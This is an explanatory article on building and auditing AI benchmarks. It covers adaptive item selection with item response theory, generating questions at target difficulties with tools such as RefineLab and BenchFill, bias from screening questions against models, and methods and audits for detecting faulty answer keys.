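Adaptive selection also avoids most questions with wrong answer keys, because it favours questions with high discrimination. In tests of 100 MMLU questions, it picked an average of 0.01 questions with known label errors, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

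### Shorter safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, so a "difficult" question is one that few models handle safely. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six such benchmarks. They held out ten models at a time, calibrated the questions on the rest, and measured the rank correlation between the short test and the full score. The table shows how many adaptive questions it took to reach a correlation of 0.90, and how well the better of two random methods did with the same number.

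| Benchmark | Questions | Adaptive questions needed | Correlation for random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Using six questions instead of 5,694 reduces the question count by 99.9%, but much of that reduction is possible because AIR-Bench is redundant, not because the selection is clever. A random 38 questions, a 99.3% reduction, already reached a correlation of 0.93. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating questions, so the adaptive method soon uses them up.

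They suggest that adaptive selection should help most when discrimination varies widely between questions. The evidence is mixed. SafetyBench has the second-widest relative variation of the six, yet random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000. Adaptive selection clearly helped on SimpleSafetyTests, which has the narrowest relative variation.

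A shortage of calibration models may explain the failure on SafetyBench. Only 29 models had answered it, which left 19 to estimate two parameters for each of more than 11,000 questions. With so few models, some questions appear highly discriminating by chance, and an adaptive test selects those questions.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measures this effect by splitting its models in half, choosing the 25 most discriminating questions using one half, and re-estimating their discrimination with the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding priors that penalise extreme values raised the figure to 68%.

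The same study, with up to 192 models, found that the advantage of adaptive selection fades as tests get longer. On three benchmarks, ten adaptive questions predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 questions the reduction was 4% to 21%, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A random sample has the same mix of questions as the full benchmark on average, so its score approaches the full score as the sample grows. Because an adaptive test has a different mix, it depends on the fitted curves to convert its results into an estimate of the full score.

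*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reported a similar result on the 12-model data of Zhou and colleagues, where selecting questions by information did not reliably beat random selection at recovering the full-benchmark ranking. The paper attributes this to the use of that ranking as the standard, not to the selection method. This defence is reasonable if the full benchmark is a poor standard, but a user who wants to predict the full-benchmark score from fewer questions should try a random sample first.

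Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed short tests, which give every model the same questions, by repeatedly adding the question that most reduced the total standard error across the calibration models. Except on HarmBench and SafetyBench, these tests reached a correlation of 0.90 with 80% to 99.8% fewer questions. Requiring questions from all four quarters of the difficulty range made little consistent difference, except on SafetyBench, where it raised the correlation at 3,000 questions from 0.82 to 0.91.

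Fixed tests also rely on new models resembling the old ones. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* reports that new models often don't, and proposes tailoring the subset to each model.

### Models beyond the hardest questions

Adaptive testing can find the hardest questions in a pool but cannot add harder ones. In the hypothetical pool with questions at −2, 0 and 2 logits, a model of ability 5 is three logits above the hardest. The adaptive test would first use all 150 hard questions, each of which gives only 0.045 units of information, compared with a maximum of 0.25. The standard error after those 150 would be 0.38 logits, and using the other 850 questions would reduce it only to 0.30. About 45 questions at a difficulty of 5 logits would be as precise as the entire pool.

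IRT scoring can make differences near the ceiling look larger without adding evidence. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scored 0.999 had failed one question in 1,000, so its exact position at the top of the scale depends heavily on that one answer and on the prior.

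A pool may also contain questions that no calibration model solved, and these all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a stronger new model soon reaches these questions. The adaptive test then has no basis for choosing among them until other strong models have answered them.

Ability estimates can predict a score under any difficulty profile, including one with harder questions than the pool contains, but uncertainty in the estimates carries over to the prediction. Suppose the target profile includes questions at 6 logits. After the 150 hard questions, the model of ability 5 has a 95% interval of roughly 4.2 to 5.8, so its expected success rate on the 6-logit questions could be anywhere from 15% to 44%. Even that range assumes that the 1PL curve still holds four logits above the hardest question tested, which can't be checked without questions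 that the pool lacks.

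## Writing new questions at a chosen difficulty

When a pool has no questions at some level of difficulty, experts can write them, a program can generate puzzles, or a language model can rewrite existing questions. RefineLab (Luo and colleagues) and BenchFill (Sun and colleagues) both use rewriting and differ most in how they check difficulty. RefineLab has a language model judge how hard a new question looks, while BenchFill tests 12 models on it.

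### How RefineLab edits a pool

RefineLab starts with a pool, a target difficulty profile and a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that language model companies charge for. It can remove questions from difficulty bands that have too many, and it can give a language model an existing question and request a new one on the same topic at a chosen level. The prompt specifies deeper reasoning, several logical steps and subtle wrong options for a hard question, and simpler language and fewer steps for an easy one.

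It takes less work to keep a multiple-choice question and its correct answer and rewrite only the wrong options (distractors). A language model lists mistakes that a student might make and writes a wrong option for each. RefineLab scores these options by how plausible they are according to the model and how much their meaning differs from the correct answer, then keeps three.

Suppose a question asks how fast a stone is falling five seconds after someone drops it. The answer, 49 metres per second, is easy to pick out if the other options are 1, 2 and 3, but harder if they are 24.5 (the average speed), 122.5 (the distance in metres) and 245 (the result of squaring the time).

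RefineLab keeps a generated question only if its Elo rating falls in the intended band. To decide which edits to make, it uses an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each variable x is 1 if RefineLab makes a particular edit to a particular question and 0 if it does not:

maximise the sum of x × gain, with the sum of x × cost no greater than the budget

RefineLab estimates how much quality each kind of edit adds and how many tokens it uses by trying it on a small batch and averaging the results. If generating a hard question uses 1,500 tokens and adds 3 units of quality, and rewriting a set of wrong options uses 600 tokens and adds 1 unit, a budget of 6,000 tokens is enough for four generated questions (12 units) or ten rewrites (10 units).

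The program treats every edit of the same kind as equally valuable, but the benefit shrinks as the pool approaches its target. Suppose a pool has 10 easy, 70 medium and 20 hard questions, and the stress-test target is 40% medium and 60% hard. Replacing ten medium questions with hard ones lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence by 0.054. The next ten replacements lower it by 0.033 and the ten after that by 0.015, but a further ten raise it slightly. The formula also has no minimum pool size, although removing questions takes almost no resources because it requires no generated text. A designer who wants to keep the pool large would have to add a minimum.

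### RefineLab's results

The next table shows the divergence from the stress-test target before and after editing. To estimate the error rates, three doctoral students judged each question in samples of 400.

| Dataset | Divergence before | Divergence after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.142 | 0.005 | 2.3% |
| RACE | 0.143 | 0.042 | 1.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.133 | 0.005 | 3.0% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.320 | 0.090 | 1.0% |
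| HumanEval | 0.131 | 0.021 | 1.8% |

A divergence of 0.005 is small, about as far from the target as a pool with 48% medium and 52% hard questions would be. The error rates are also low, although with 400 questions the 2.3% for MMLU has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 6.5% of the original MMLU questions contain errors.

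Editing also spread out the models' scores. On GSM8K, the range of the top five models' scores grew from 2.2 points to 11.8, and the gap between o4-mini and the much weaker Mistral 8x7B grew from 30.8 points to 49.4. On HumanEval, the top-five range grew from 0.6 points (one question out of 164) to 13.4.

Harder questions alone could explain the wider spread between models on GSM8K. If the best and fifth-best models scored 97.2% and 95% on the original, their abilities would differ by about 0.6 logits under the 1PL model, and their scores would differ by about 15 points on questions matched to their level. But RefineLab also changed the mix of topics. For example, it added hard geometry questions, and Llama-3-70B's accuracy on geometry fell by more than 60%. Some of the wider spread may therefore reflect differences in geometry skill.

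### A judge that checks its own work

The divergence figures are weaker evidence than the models' scores. GPT-4o writes the new questions by default and also judges their difficulty, and RefineLab discards any question that the judge places in the wrong band. The final divergence is therefore low partly because of this filtering. The human reviewers checked whether the questions and answers were correct, but not how difficult the questions were.

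Suppose half the questions written as hard really are hard, and the judge labels hard and easier questions correctly 70% of the time. Only 70% of the questions it accepts as hard will be hard, but the reported profile will still match the target. The judge also sees the reference question's difficulty label in each comparison, so it can rely on the label instead of working out how hard the question is.

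A budget test on a tenth of MMLU gave much weaker results. Luo and colleagues compared RefineLab with a greedy method, which starts with the edits that gain the most per token, and with a method that splits the budget evenly among the kinds of edit. The table shows the remaining difficulty divergence. The full budget covers every edit on the sample.

| Method | Quarter budget | Half budget | Full budget |
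|---|---|---|---|
| RefineLab | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Greedy | 0.328 | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Even split | 0.418 | 0.397 | 0.412 |

At full budget, RefineLab's sample still had a divergence of 0.295 from its target, about twice the 0.142 for the whole of MMLU before editing. If the target was the default stress test, a pool of 35% easy, 52% medium and 13% hard questions would have about the same divergence as the sample. Luo and colleagues do not give the sample's starting divergence, so it is unclear how much the edits helped. A random tenth of MMLU should start near 0.142, which suggests that the sample was unusual or that the two experiments measured difficulty differently.

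The greedy method did better than RefineLab at a quarter of the budget and worse at the two larger budgets. In theory, the two should hardly differ. To save computing time, RefineLab first allows fractional values of x and then rounds them. When the budget is the only constraint, the best fractional solution is the greedy rule, which makes the edits in order of gain per token until the tokens run out. The differences in the table must come from details outside the published formula, or from chance.

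RefineLab is a reasonable way to draft harder questions in bulk, and its edits cost no more than about three cents per question. The designer should still run models on the drafts before relying on their difficulty labels.

### How BenchFill fills a gap

BenchFill adds questions where a benchmark has a coverage gap. The search for one new question goes as follows:

1. Find the widest gap between neighbouring questions and take its midpoint as the target difficulty.
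2. Choose the four questions closest to the target as parents.
3. Have a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrite each parent into four new questions. The prompt gives the target and up to 16 nearby questions with their difficulties, half of them easier than the target and half harder.
4. Have another model, GPT-5.4, check the answers, and discard questions whose answers are wrong.
5. Run the 12 calibration models on the remaining questions and place each one on the existing difficulty scale.
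6. Add these questions to the possible parents and repeat. Stop when a question is within 0.01 of the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, or after eight rounds.

At least three human experts then check the closest question before it joins the benchmark. The rewrites can be slight. One original question was how many white rooks fit on an 8 × 8 chessboard with 6 black rooks if rooks may attack only the opposite colour. BenchFill's version has a 9 × 9 board and 7 black rooks. The estimated difficulty rose from 0.864 to 0.886, against a target of 0.885.

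Sun and colleagues added three questions to each of eight benchmarks and measured how much the combined width of the three widest gaps shrank. Their baseline generated the same number of candidates from randomly chosen parents, without the nearby examples or the feedback between rounds. The ideal column shows how much the combined width would shrink if the three questions fell exactly at the midpoints.

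| Benchmark | Attempts per model | Baseline | BenchFill | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 32 | 6.9% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| AIME25 | 32 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| AIME26 | 32 | 17.9% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| AMC23 | 32 | 24.5% | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| Gaokao2023en | 8 | 11.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| BBH, three objects | 4 | 14.8% | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| MMLU-Pro biology | 4 | 22.2% | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 4 | 14.9% | 21.1% | 23.4% |
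| Average | | 17.5% | 32.7% | 35.1% |

Even if three new questions each halve one of the three widest gaps, the sum of the three widest gaps falls by less than 50%, because gaps that weren't halved are then among the top three. If the five widest gaps are 0.18, 0.12, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, the top three add up to 0.39. After these insertions, the three widest gaps are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.08, which add up to 0.26, a reduction of a third.

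The rewriting model seems able to gauge difficulty to some extent on its own. In the first round, before it had any feedback on its questions, higher targets usually produced harder questions on average. Later rounds generally brought the questions closer to the target.

BenchFill replaced one candidate that had a wrong answer, and all 24 questions then passed the human review unchanged. Because the sample is so small, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 12%.

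BenchFill always targets a difficulty between those of two existing questions, so it cannot extend a benchmark beyond its hardest question. It can improve a pool that has a gap in the middle of its difficulty range, but it doesn't give a saturated benchmark more headroom.

Rewritten questions may also add less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Sun and colleagues released larger versions of four competition sets, expanding AMC23 from 40 questions to 80 and the three AIME sets from 30 each to between 50 and 53. If the 80 AMC23 questions were 40 originals, each paired with one rewrite, and results within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 53 unrelated questions.

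### The cost of searching

Each round produces up to 16 candidates. With 12 models and 32 attempts per model, calibrating all 16 takes 16 × 12 × 32 = 6,144 answers. Two such rounds take 12,288 answers, more than the 11,520 used to calibrate all 30 questions of an original AIME set. A search that ran for all eight rounds would use up to 49,152 answers to add one question.

Benchmarks with fewer attempts per question require fewer answers per round, 1,536 with eight attempts and 768 with four. The search can also stop early, and questions with wrong answers never reach the 12 models. An evaluator could reduce the total further by running a few attempts on every candidate and the full number only on those near the target difficulty.

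### Picking the closest of many estimates

BenchFill's chosen questions were on average 0.005 from their targets, compared with 0.048 for the baseline. Both figures overstate the accuracy, because the same noisy estimates were used to choose the questions and to report their difficulty. A candidate's estimated difficulty can match the target because its true difficulty does or because of an error in the estimate. The more candidates the search tries, the more likely it is to find a near-perfect match that is due to error.

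Suppose the candidates' true difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.10 around the target and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, which is about what 32 attempts by each of 12 models would give if the scale spans 6 logits. After three rounds and 48 candidates, the closest estimate will be about 0.003 from the target on average, but that question's true difficulty will be about 0.023 away.

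An error of that size does little harm in a wide gap. AIME24's widest gap was 0.179, so with a question 0.023 off centre, the larger remaining gap is about 0.11 instead of 0.09. IFEval's widest gap was only 0.046, and the models made four attempts per question. The standard error is probably about 0.06, so a question that seems to be in the middle of the gap has only about a one in three chance of being inside it.

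Running the models again on the chosen question and reporting only the new estimate would remove this bias. On an AIME set, that takes 384 answers, far fewer than one round of the search. The selection rule favoured BenchFill and the baseline alike, so it doesn't explain why BenchFill came closer.

### What the detection test measured

Sun and colleagues also tested whether adding one question could reveal an improvement that the original benchmark missed. They chose a gap in each of three AIME sets and further trained a model to improve it near that gap. The model attempted every question 32 times before and after training. All three sets showed a statistically significant gain with a BenchFill question added, but none did in their original form or with a baseline question added.

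Each model's gain on the added question can be calculated from the published averages. It is 31 times the average gain over all 31 questions, minus 30 times the average gain over the original 30. For AIME24, that is 31 × 2.419 − 30 × 0.104, or 71.9 points.

| Benchmark and model | Average gain, original 30 questions | Average gain with BenchFill question | Gain on BenchFill question | Gain on baseline question |
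|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | 0.104 | 2.419 | 72 | 3 |
| AIME25, Phi-4 | 1.042 | 3.730 | 84 | −3 |
| AIME26, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.208 | 3.427 | 100 | −3 |

Llama-3.1-8B went from 0 correct attempts out of 32 on the added question to 32, while Olmo's total on the 30 original AIME24 questions rose by one success in 960 attempts.

Under the 1PL model, a gain of 72 points on one question requires ability to rise by at least 3.6 logits, which would also raise the success rate on a question half a logit away by about 70 points. The results look more like a model learning one particular question, or a close variant of it, than a general improvement at that level of difficulty.

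Sun and colleagues describe the training only as mild supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and do not say which questions it used. The test shows that a benchmark can detect a very large gain on a question it contains. Showing that filling a gap helps detect broader progress would require training questions that are as difficult as the added question but do not resemble it.

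### Adding answer options

MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question where MMLU has four, so the chance of a correct blind guess falls from 25% to 10%. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. With ten options, a question at the model's level also gives 0.20 units of information, compared with the 0.15 calculated earlier for four.

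Adding answer options does little to separate the strongest models unless some of the new options are tempting. A model that knows 95% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score about 96.3% with four options and 95.5% with ten. MMLU-Pro also removed easy questions and added new ones from other sources, so the extra options account for only part of its difficulty.

Open-ended questions nearly eliminate guessing. *AutoLogi* (2025) generates logic puzzles that a model must answer with a full written solution. A program checks the solution against the puzzle's rules, so many solutions can be correct and the benchmark doesn't need a single listed answer.

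### Generating puzzles with a difficulty setting

A program can also generate the questions and control their difficulty through settings such as puzzle size. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels, from trivial to hard for people, and varies the grid size and number of clues. It has five puzzles of each kind at each level, for a total of 420. If these leak into training data, the program can generate new ones at the same settings.

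*CogniLoad* (2025) has separate settings for a logic puzzle's intrinsic difficulty, the number of statements it contains, and the share of those statements that matter to the answer. A researcher can therefore change one setting at a time, such as lengthening a puzzle without making its logic more complicated, and see which change causes a model to fail.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used tasks that are easy but tedious for people. Models of the time, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed once the task settings were high enough. Long tasks are hard even when each step is easy, because the chance of making at least one error grows with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, correctly completes a 7-step task 93% of the time, a 69-step task 50% of the time and a 230-step task 10% of the time. A designer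 can adjust the length to reach a chosen difficulty for almost any model, but the task then measures reliability over many steps more than knowledge or insight.

The settings still need calibrating. If models solve 80% of puzzles on one grid size and 20% on the next, there is a large gap of about 2.8 logits between the two sizes. Changing the number of clues may produce puzzles in between. Generated puzzles seem to fit a single difficulty scale well. On ZebraLogic, models did worse on the easier of two puzzles in only 6% of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, compared with 26% for MedQA. But generated puzzles are a poor substitute for questions about chemistry or law.

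Language models can also write puzzles to challenge each other. In *The Token Games* (2026), 18 models competed in such duels and received Elo ratings based on the results. The rankings closely matched those from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, and the duels cost about $2,400 in total. The puzzles can get harder as the models improve, which avoids a fixed ceiling. However, writing good puzzles was very hard for the models, and a set of duels doesn't provide a fixed pool of questions with a known difficulty profile.

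### Screening expert questions against current models

The most direct way to get hard questions is to have experts write them and keep only those that current models fail. Nearly 1,000 contributors produced the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) this way. Contributors first tried each draft on several leading models. A short-answer question passed if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

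The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the screen. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve them, and the organisers and other experts chose the final set. The $500,000 prize fund comes to $200 per question kept, not counting the reviewers' time.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% on the finished benchmark. Phan and colleagues say these low scores are partly by design. The scores are above zero because models answer inconsistently and sometimes solve a question they failed during screening. They also warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

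Removing draft questions that a model solves can make that model look worse than equally able rivals. Suppose models A and B each solve half of the drafts: 35% are solved by both, 15% only by A, 15% only by B, and 35% by neither. If the designer removes every draft that A solved, A will score 0% on the rest and B will score 30%. The makers of *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science tasks, discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models solved, and they expect the benchmark to be biased against those models. Screening with models from several companies spreads the disadvantage, but models not used for screening still benefit.

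A screen also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 3% of drafts have wrong answer keys and models solve 80% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 drafts, about 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones would pass, so 13% of the surviving questions would be faulty. Expert review has to catch these. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam had incorrect or physically impossible answers.

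A pass-or-fail screen ensures that questions are hard for current models but doesn't measure how hard they are. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, uses a graded screen. Claude Haiku 4.5 answers each question five times, and another model scores each answer by the share of points it covers on an expert's checklist. Questions pass if their average score is 60% or less. The final set has 100 hard questions, scoring up to 30%, and 137 medium ones, scoring between 30% and 50%. A designer could use such scores to fill several difficulty bands, but with only one solver, the bands depend on that model's strengths.

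Passing a screen is weak evidence that a question will stay hard for long. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues themselves thought models might exceed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 56.8%, according to Anthropic's results as reproduced on a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

That score is for reasoning alone. With web search and code execution, the model reached 64.7%. Part of the rise since early 2025 comes from the screening, which lowered early scores by excluding questions that models of that time could solve.

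If all the questions were equally difficult, rising from 8% to 56.8% would take a gain of 2.7 logits. The same gain would raise the best model's success rate on a question from 50% to about 94%.

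## Checking the new pool and keeping its difficulty current

Shifting a pool toward harder questions usually also raises its share of faulty ones, so the new pool needs checking before anyone relies on its scores. It also needs upkeep, because models improve and questions leak into training data.

### Why faulty questions collect at the hard end

A question with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard one, because capable models rarely give the listed answer. Suppose 3% of a pool of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and all 30 rank among the hardest 100. If a designer keeps only those 100, 30% of the new pool will have wrong keys, and a perfect model would score about 70% on it.

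Fitting an IRT model does not correct this. Land and Bikel (2026) explain in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that when strong models keep missing the listed answer, a two- or three-parameter IRT model can account for the failures only through the question's difficulty or discrimination.

One GSM8K question asks how many reports Vince staples between 8 AM and 11 PM at 30 reports every 15 minutes. The answer is 1,800, but the answer key lists 360 because its author counted only three hours. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) put the question 20 times to each of six Qwen3 models. From the smallest model to the largest, the grader accepted 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 answers. That is 23% overall, so the wrong key makes a simple arithmetic problem look hard.

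Checking only the hardest questions would miss some faulty ones. One MMLU question about logical fallacies lists the same fallacy twice, once in English and once in Latin, but accepts only the English name. The six models were marked correct on 60 of 120 attempts, so the question appears to be of medium difficulty.

### Correlation with the rest of the test

The simplest check is to correlate each question's results with the models' scores on all the other questions. The next table shows an invented example with six models, where 1 means the grader accepted the answer.

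| Score on the other questions | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Wrong key, matched only by luck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Wrong key that matches a common mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.88 |

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show why a negative correlation is suspicious. If a model's total score contains everything the answers reveal about its ability, the 1PL formula must hold. A stronger model then has a better chance on every question, so results on any two questions should be positively correlated, as should results on any question and the total score.

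Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, list similar checks, such as removing a question and seeing whether the test's reliability changes. They also warn that AI benchmarks strain the assumptions behind these checks, because the questions vary in type and the data are often sparse.

A low correlation does not prove that a question is faulty. A geometry question in a pool that is mostly algebra may correlate weakly with the rest because it needs a different skill. Sound but very hard questions can also fall below a fixed minimum correlation. If only the best of 60 models solves a question, and the models' scores are evenly spaced, the correlation is 0.22.

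### Misfit and reversals

Another check compares each model's results with the fitted IRT curve. In the earlier example of placing a new question on a scale, three models with abilities of −1, 0.5 and 2 each made ten attempts, and the estimated difficulty was 0.87. For each model, the evaluator squares the difference between observed and expected successes and divides by the variance, then adds the three values. If the question fits the curve, the total should be around 2.

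The total is 0.2 when three models, ordered from weakest to strongest, have 1, 4 and 8 successes. Reversing the counts leaves the estimated difficulty unchanged but raises the total to 62.

Land and Bikel look for questions on which success falls as ability rises. They use a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling to the three-parameter one, and fit each question twice, once with the ceiling at 1, so that the probability of success rises with ability toward 1, and once with the ceiling at 0, so that it falls from the guessing level toward 0. They flag the question if the falling curve makes the observed answers more probable.

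Hu and colleagues put the models in order of overall accuracy and find the best-fitting curve that never falls from one model to the next, without assuming that it is S-shaped. For the stapling question, that curve is flat at 23% and fits far worse than the models' separate success rates. None of the researchers' simulations of questions without reversals produced a misfit that large.

### How often flagged questions were faulty

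These checks flag questions that may be faulty, but someone still has to read them. Two audits of coding benchmarks also used model failures to choose tasks for review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers a set of 500 software tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. The table compares these with the audits by Land and Bikel and by Truong and colleagues.

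| Benchmarks audited | Reason for suspicion | Questions flagged or reviewed | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks | Success falls as ability rises | 874 of 19,164 | 81%, including questions with no single best answer |
| Nine capability and safety benchmarks | Low correlation with other questions | 50 per benchmark | Up to 84% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's o3 did not solve the task consistently | 138 of 500 | 59% |
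| SWE-Bench Pro | Automated review of tasks, tests and attempts | 286 of 731 | 70% or 87%, depending on the reviewers |

The 81% depends on GPT-5.4, which judged the questions after reading other models' arguments for and against the listed answer. Land and Bikel checked the highest-ranked flags by hand and found that GPT-5.4 was usually right but sometimes defended an answer that was a matter of taste. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, not counting matters of taste.

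Flagging also misses many faults. In the same study, about 3% of the unflagged questions, or roughly 550, were faulty or had no single best answer. About 710 of the flagged questions had these problems, so the method found only a little over half of the total. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, report the same weakness in a method that uses the probabilities models assign to answer options. The method was better than random inspection at finding faults, but it missed too many to replace a full review.

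Truong and colleagues had experts read the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks, and the 84% figure is for the benchmark with the best result. On GSM8K, their expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. Many of the problems were in the grading software, which in one case accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had some fault, and 28 of those were grading errors. When the grader is at fault, fixing it is better than deleting the questions.

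Hu and colleagues flagged between 4% and 58% of a benchmark's questions, depending on the benchmark and the models, but they report only one confirmed fault per benchmark and no overall fault rate. Their highest rates were on GPQA, where they flagged about half the questions with each of three groups of six models. Land and Bikel used 114 models and flagged only 4% of the questions they fitted from GPQA's Diamond subset.

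Most of that difference probably comes from weak models guessing rather than from faulty questions. The two smallest Qwen3 models scored about 29% on GPQA, barely above chance. A weak model that keeps choosing the same option can get all 20 attempts at a question right by luck, and a stronger model that reasons to a different option then appears worse on that question. Asking the same six models more times does not remove this effect.

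Even a large group of models will wrongly flag some questions that have tempting wrong options. Land and Bikel treated all six of their GPQA flags as false alarms, because judging the questions takes expert knowledge. Usually, weaker models guessed while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. Only an expert can tell such a question from one with a wrong answer key.

### How many models the checks need

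Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but a designer with about a dozen models can still get useful results. When Land and Bikel cut their group from 114 models to 15, the share of the 100 most suspicious questions that had wrong labels fell from 98% to 85%. With seven models, it was 71%. At those sizes, listing the questions that the strongest models most often missed worked about as well as the curve fitting.

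Questions that every model fails need a separate review, since no correlation or curve can be calculated for them. Land and Bikel read all 27 they found. Most had wrong labels, and the rest had no clear best answer. Their benchmarks mostly ask models to choose between two responses, so the proportion of flawed questions could be much lower among research-level mathematics problems that every model fails.

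### What two coding audits found

Expert review before release does not catch every faulty question either. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select the final 500. For the February 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found faults in about 82 of these tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

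In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

If a model could never solve the 82 faulty tasks honestly, its highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Nearly all the points still to be gained were therefore on tasks that a good programmer could fail.

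Faults on SWE-Bench Pro also made some tasks too easy. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, which is more than the share either group considered sound. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 28% of the broken ones by the first count, or 42% by the second. This can happen when tests check too little and an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

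### Recomputing the profile after corrections

When reviewers correct an answer key, the evaluator can regrade the saved answers without rerunning the models. The correction may completely change the question's difficulty. With the right key, the three largest Qwen3 models would succeed on the stapling question in all 60 of their attempts, so it would move from hard to easy.

The designer should therefore fit the difficulties again after the review and compare the new profile with the target. In the example where 30 of the hardest 100 questions were faulty, the designer has to write 30 new hard questions.

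Corrections can also change rankings, because a wrong answer key penalises models that find the right answer. Truong and colleagues cite a revision of GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

### The bias of screening against particular models

Choosing questions because particular models fail them puts those models at a disadvantage, even if the screen is less strict than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Patel and colleagues told the people writing problems for their GIM benchmark that at least two of three chosen models should fail each problem.

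Suppose four models each solve half of the drafts independently, and the designer screens with three of them. On half of the drafts, at least two of the three fail. Each screening model solves 25% of those drafts, while the fourth model still solves 50%. The gap would be smaller in practice because models tend to fail the same questions.

Part of the gap may also be bad luck, which disappears on new attempts, while failures caused by missing knowledge persist. The designer should therefore discard the screening answers and calibrate the questions on new attempts. Comparing the difficulty estimates with and without the screening models shows how much bias remains.

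In a related experiment, Hu and colleagues found that selected questions separated Qwen3 models more widely when those models' own answers had guided the selection. They chose sets of 100 questions meant to separate models well, using answers from either Qwen3 models or a mixed group, and tested both sets on the Qwen3 models. On GPQA, the total gap between neighbouring models was 2.9 times as large as on the full benchmark with the Qwen3-based set, but only 1.5 times as large with the mixed-group set. On the factual benchmark PopQA, the figures were 6.1 and 3.3.

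The choice of models also affected rankings. On MATH, questions chosen using the Qwen3 models' answers reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the Qwen3 models exactly, while questions chosen using the mixed group's answers had a rank correlation of only 0.72. The researchers selected questions that separate models, rather than questions that models get wrong, so this is indirect evidence about screening. But it shows that a set of questions can look much better when tested on the models whose answers were used to choose it.

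### Aligning old and new scales

The difficulty scale has no natural zero, so refitting can shift it. If a program sets the average ability of the calibration models to zero, refitting with stronger models gives the same questions lower difficulties.

Anchor questions solve this problem because they stay unchanged from one calibration to the next, so any common shift in their difficulties shows how far the scale has moved. If the anchors' average difficulty falls from 0.4 to −0.6 after refitting with newer models, the evaluator adds 1.0 to every difficulty and ability on the new scale. A new question at 0.8 then moves to 1.8, and a model at 0.5 moves to 1.5.

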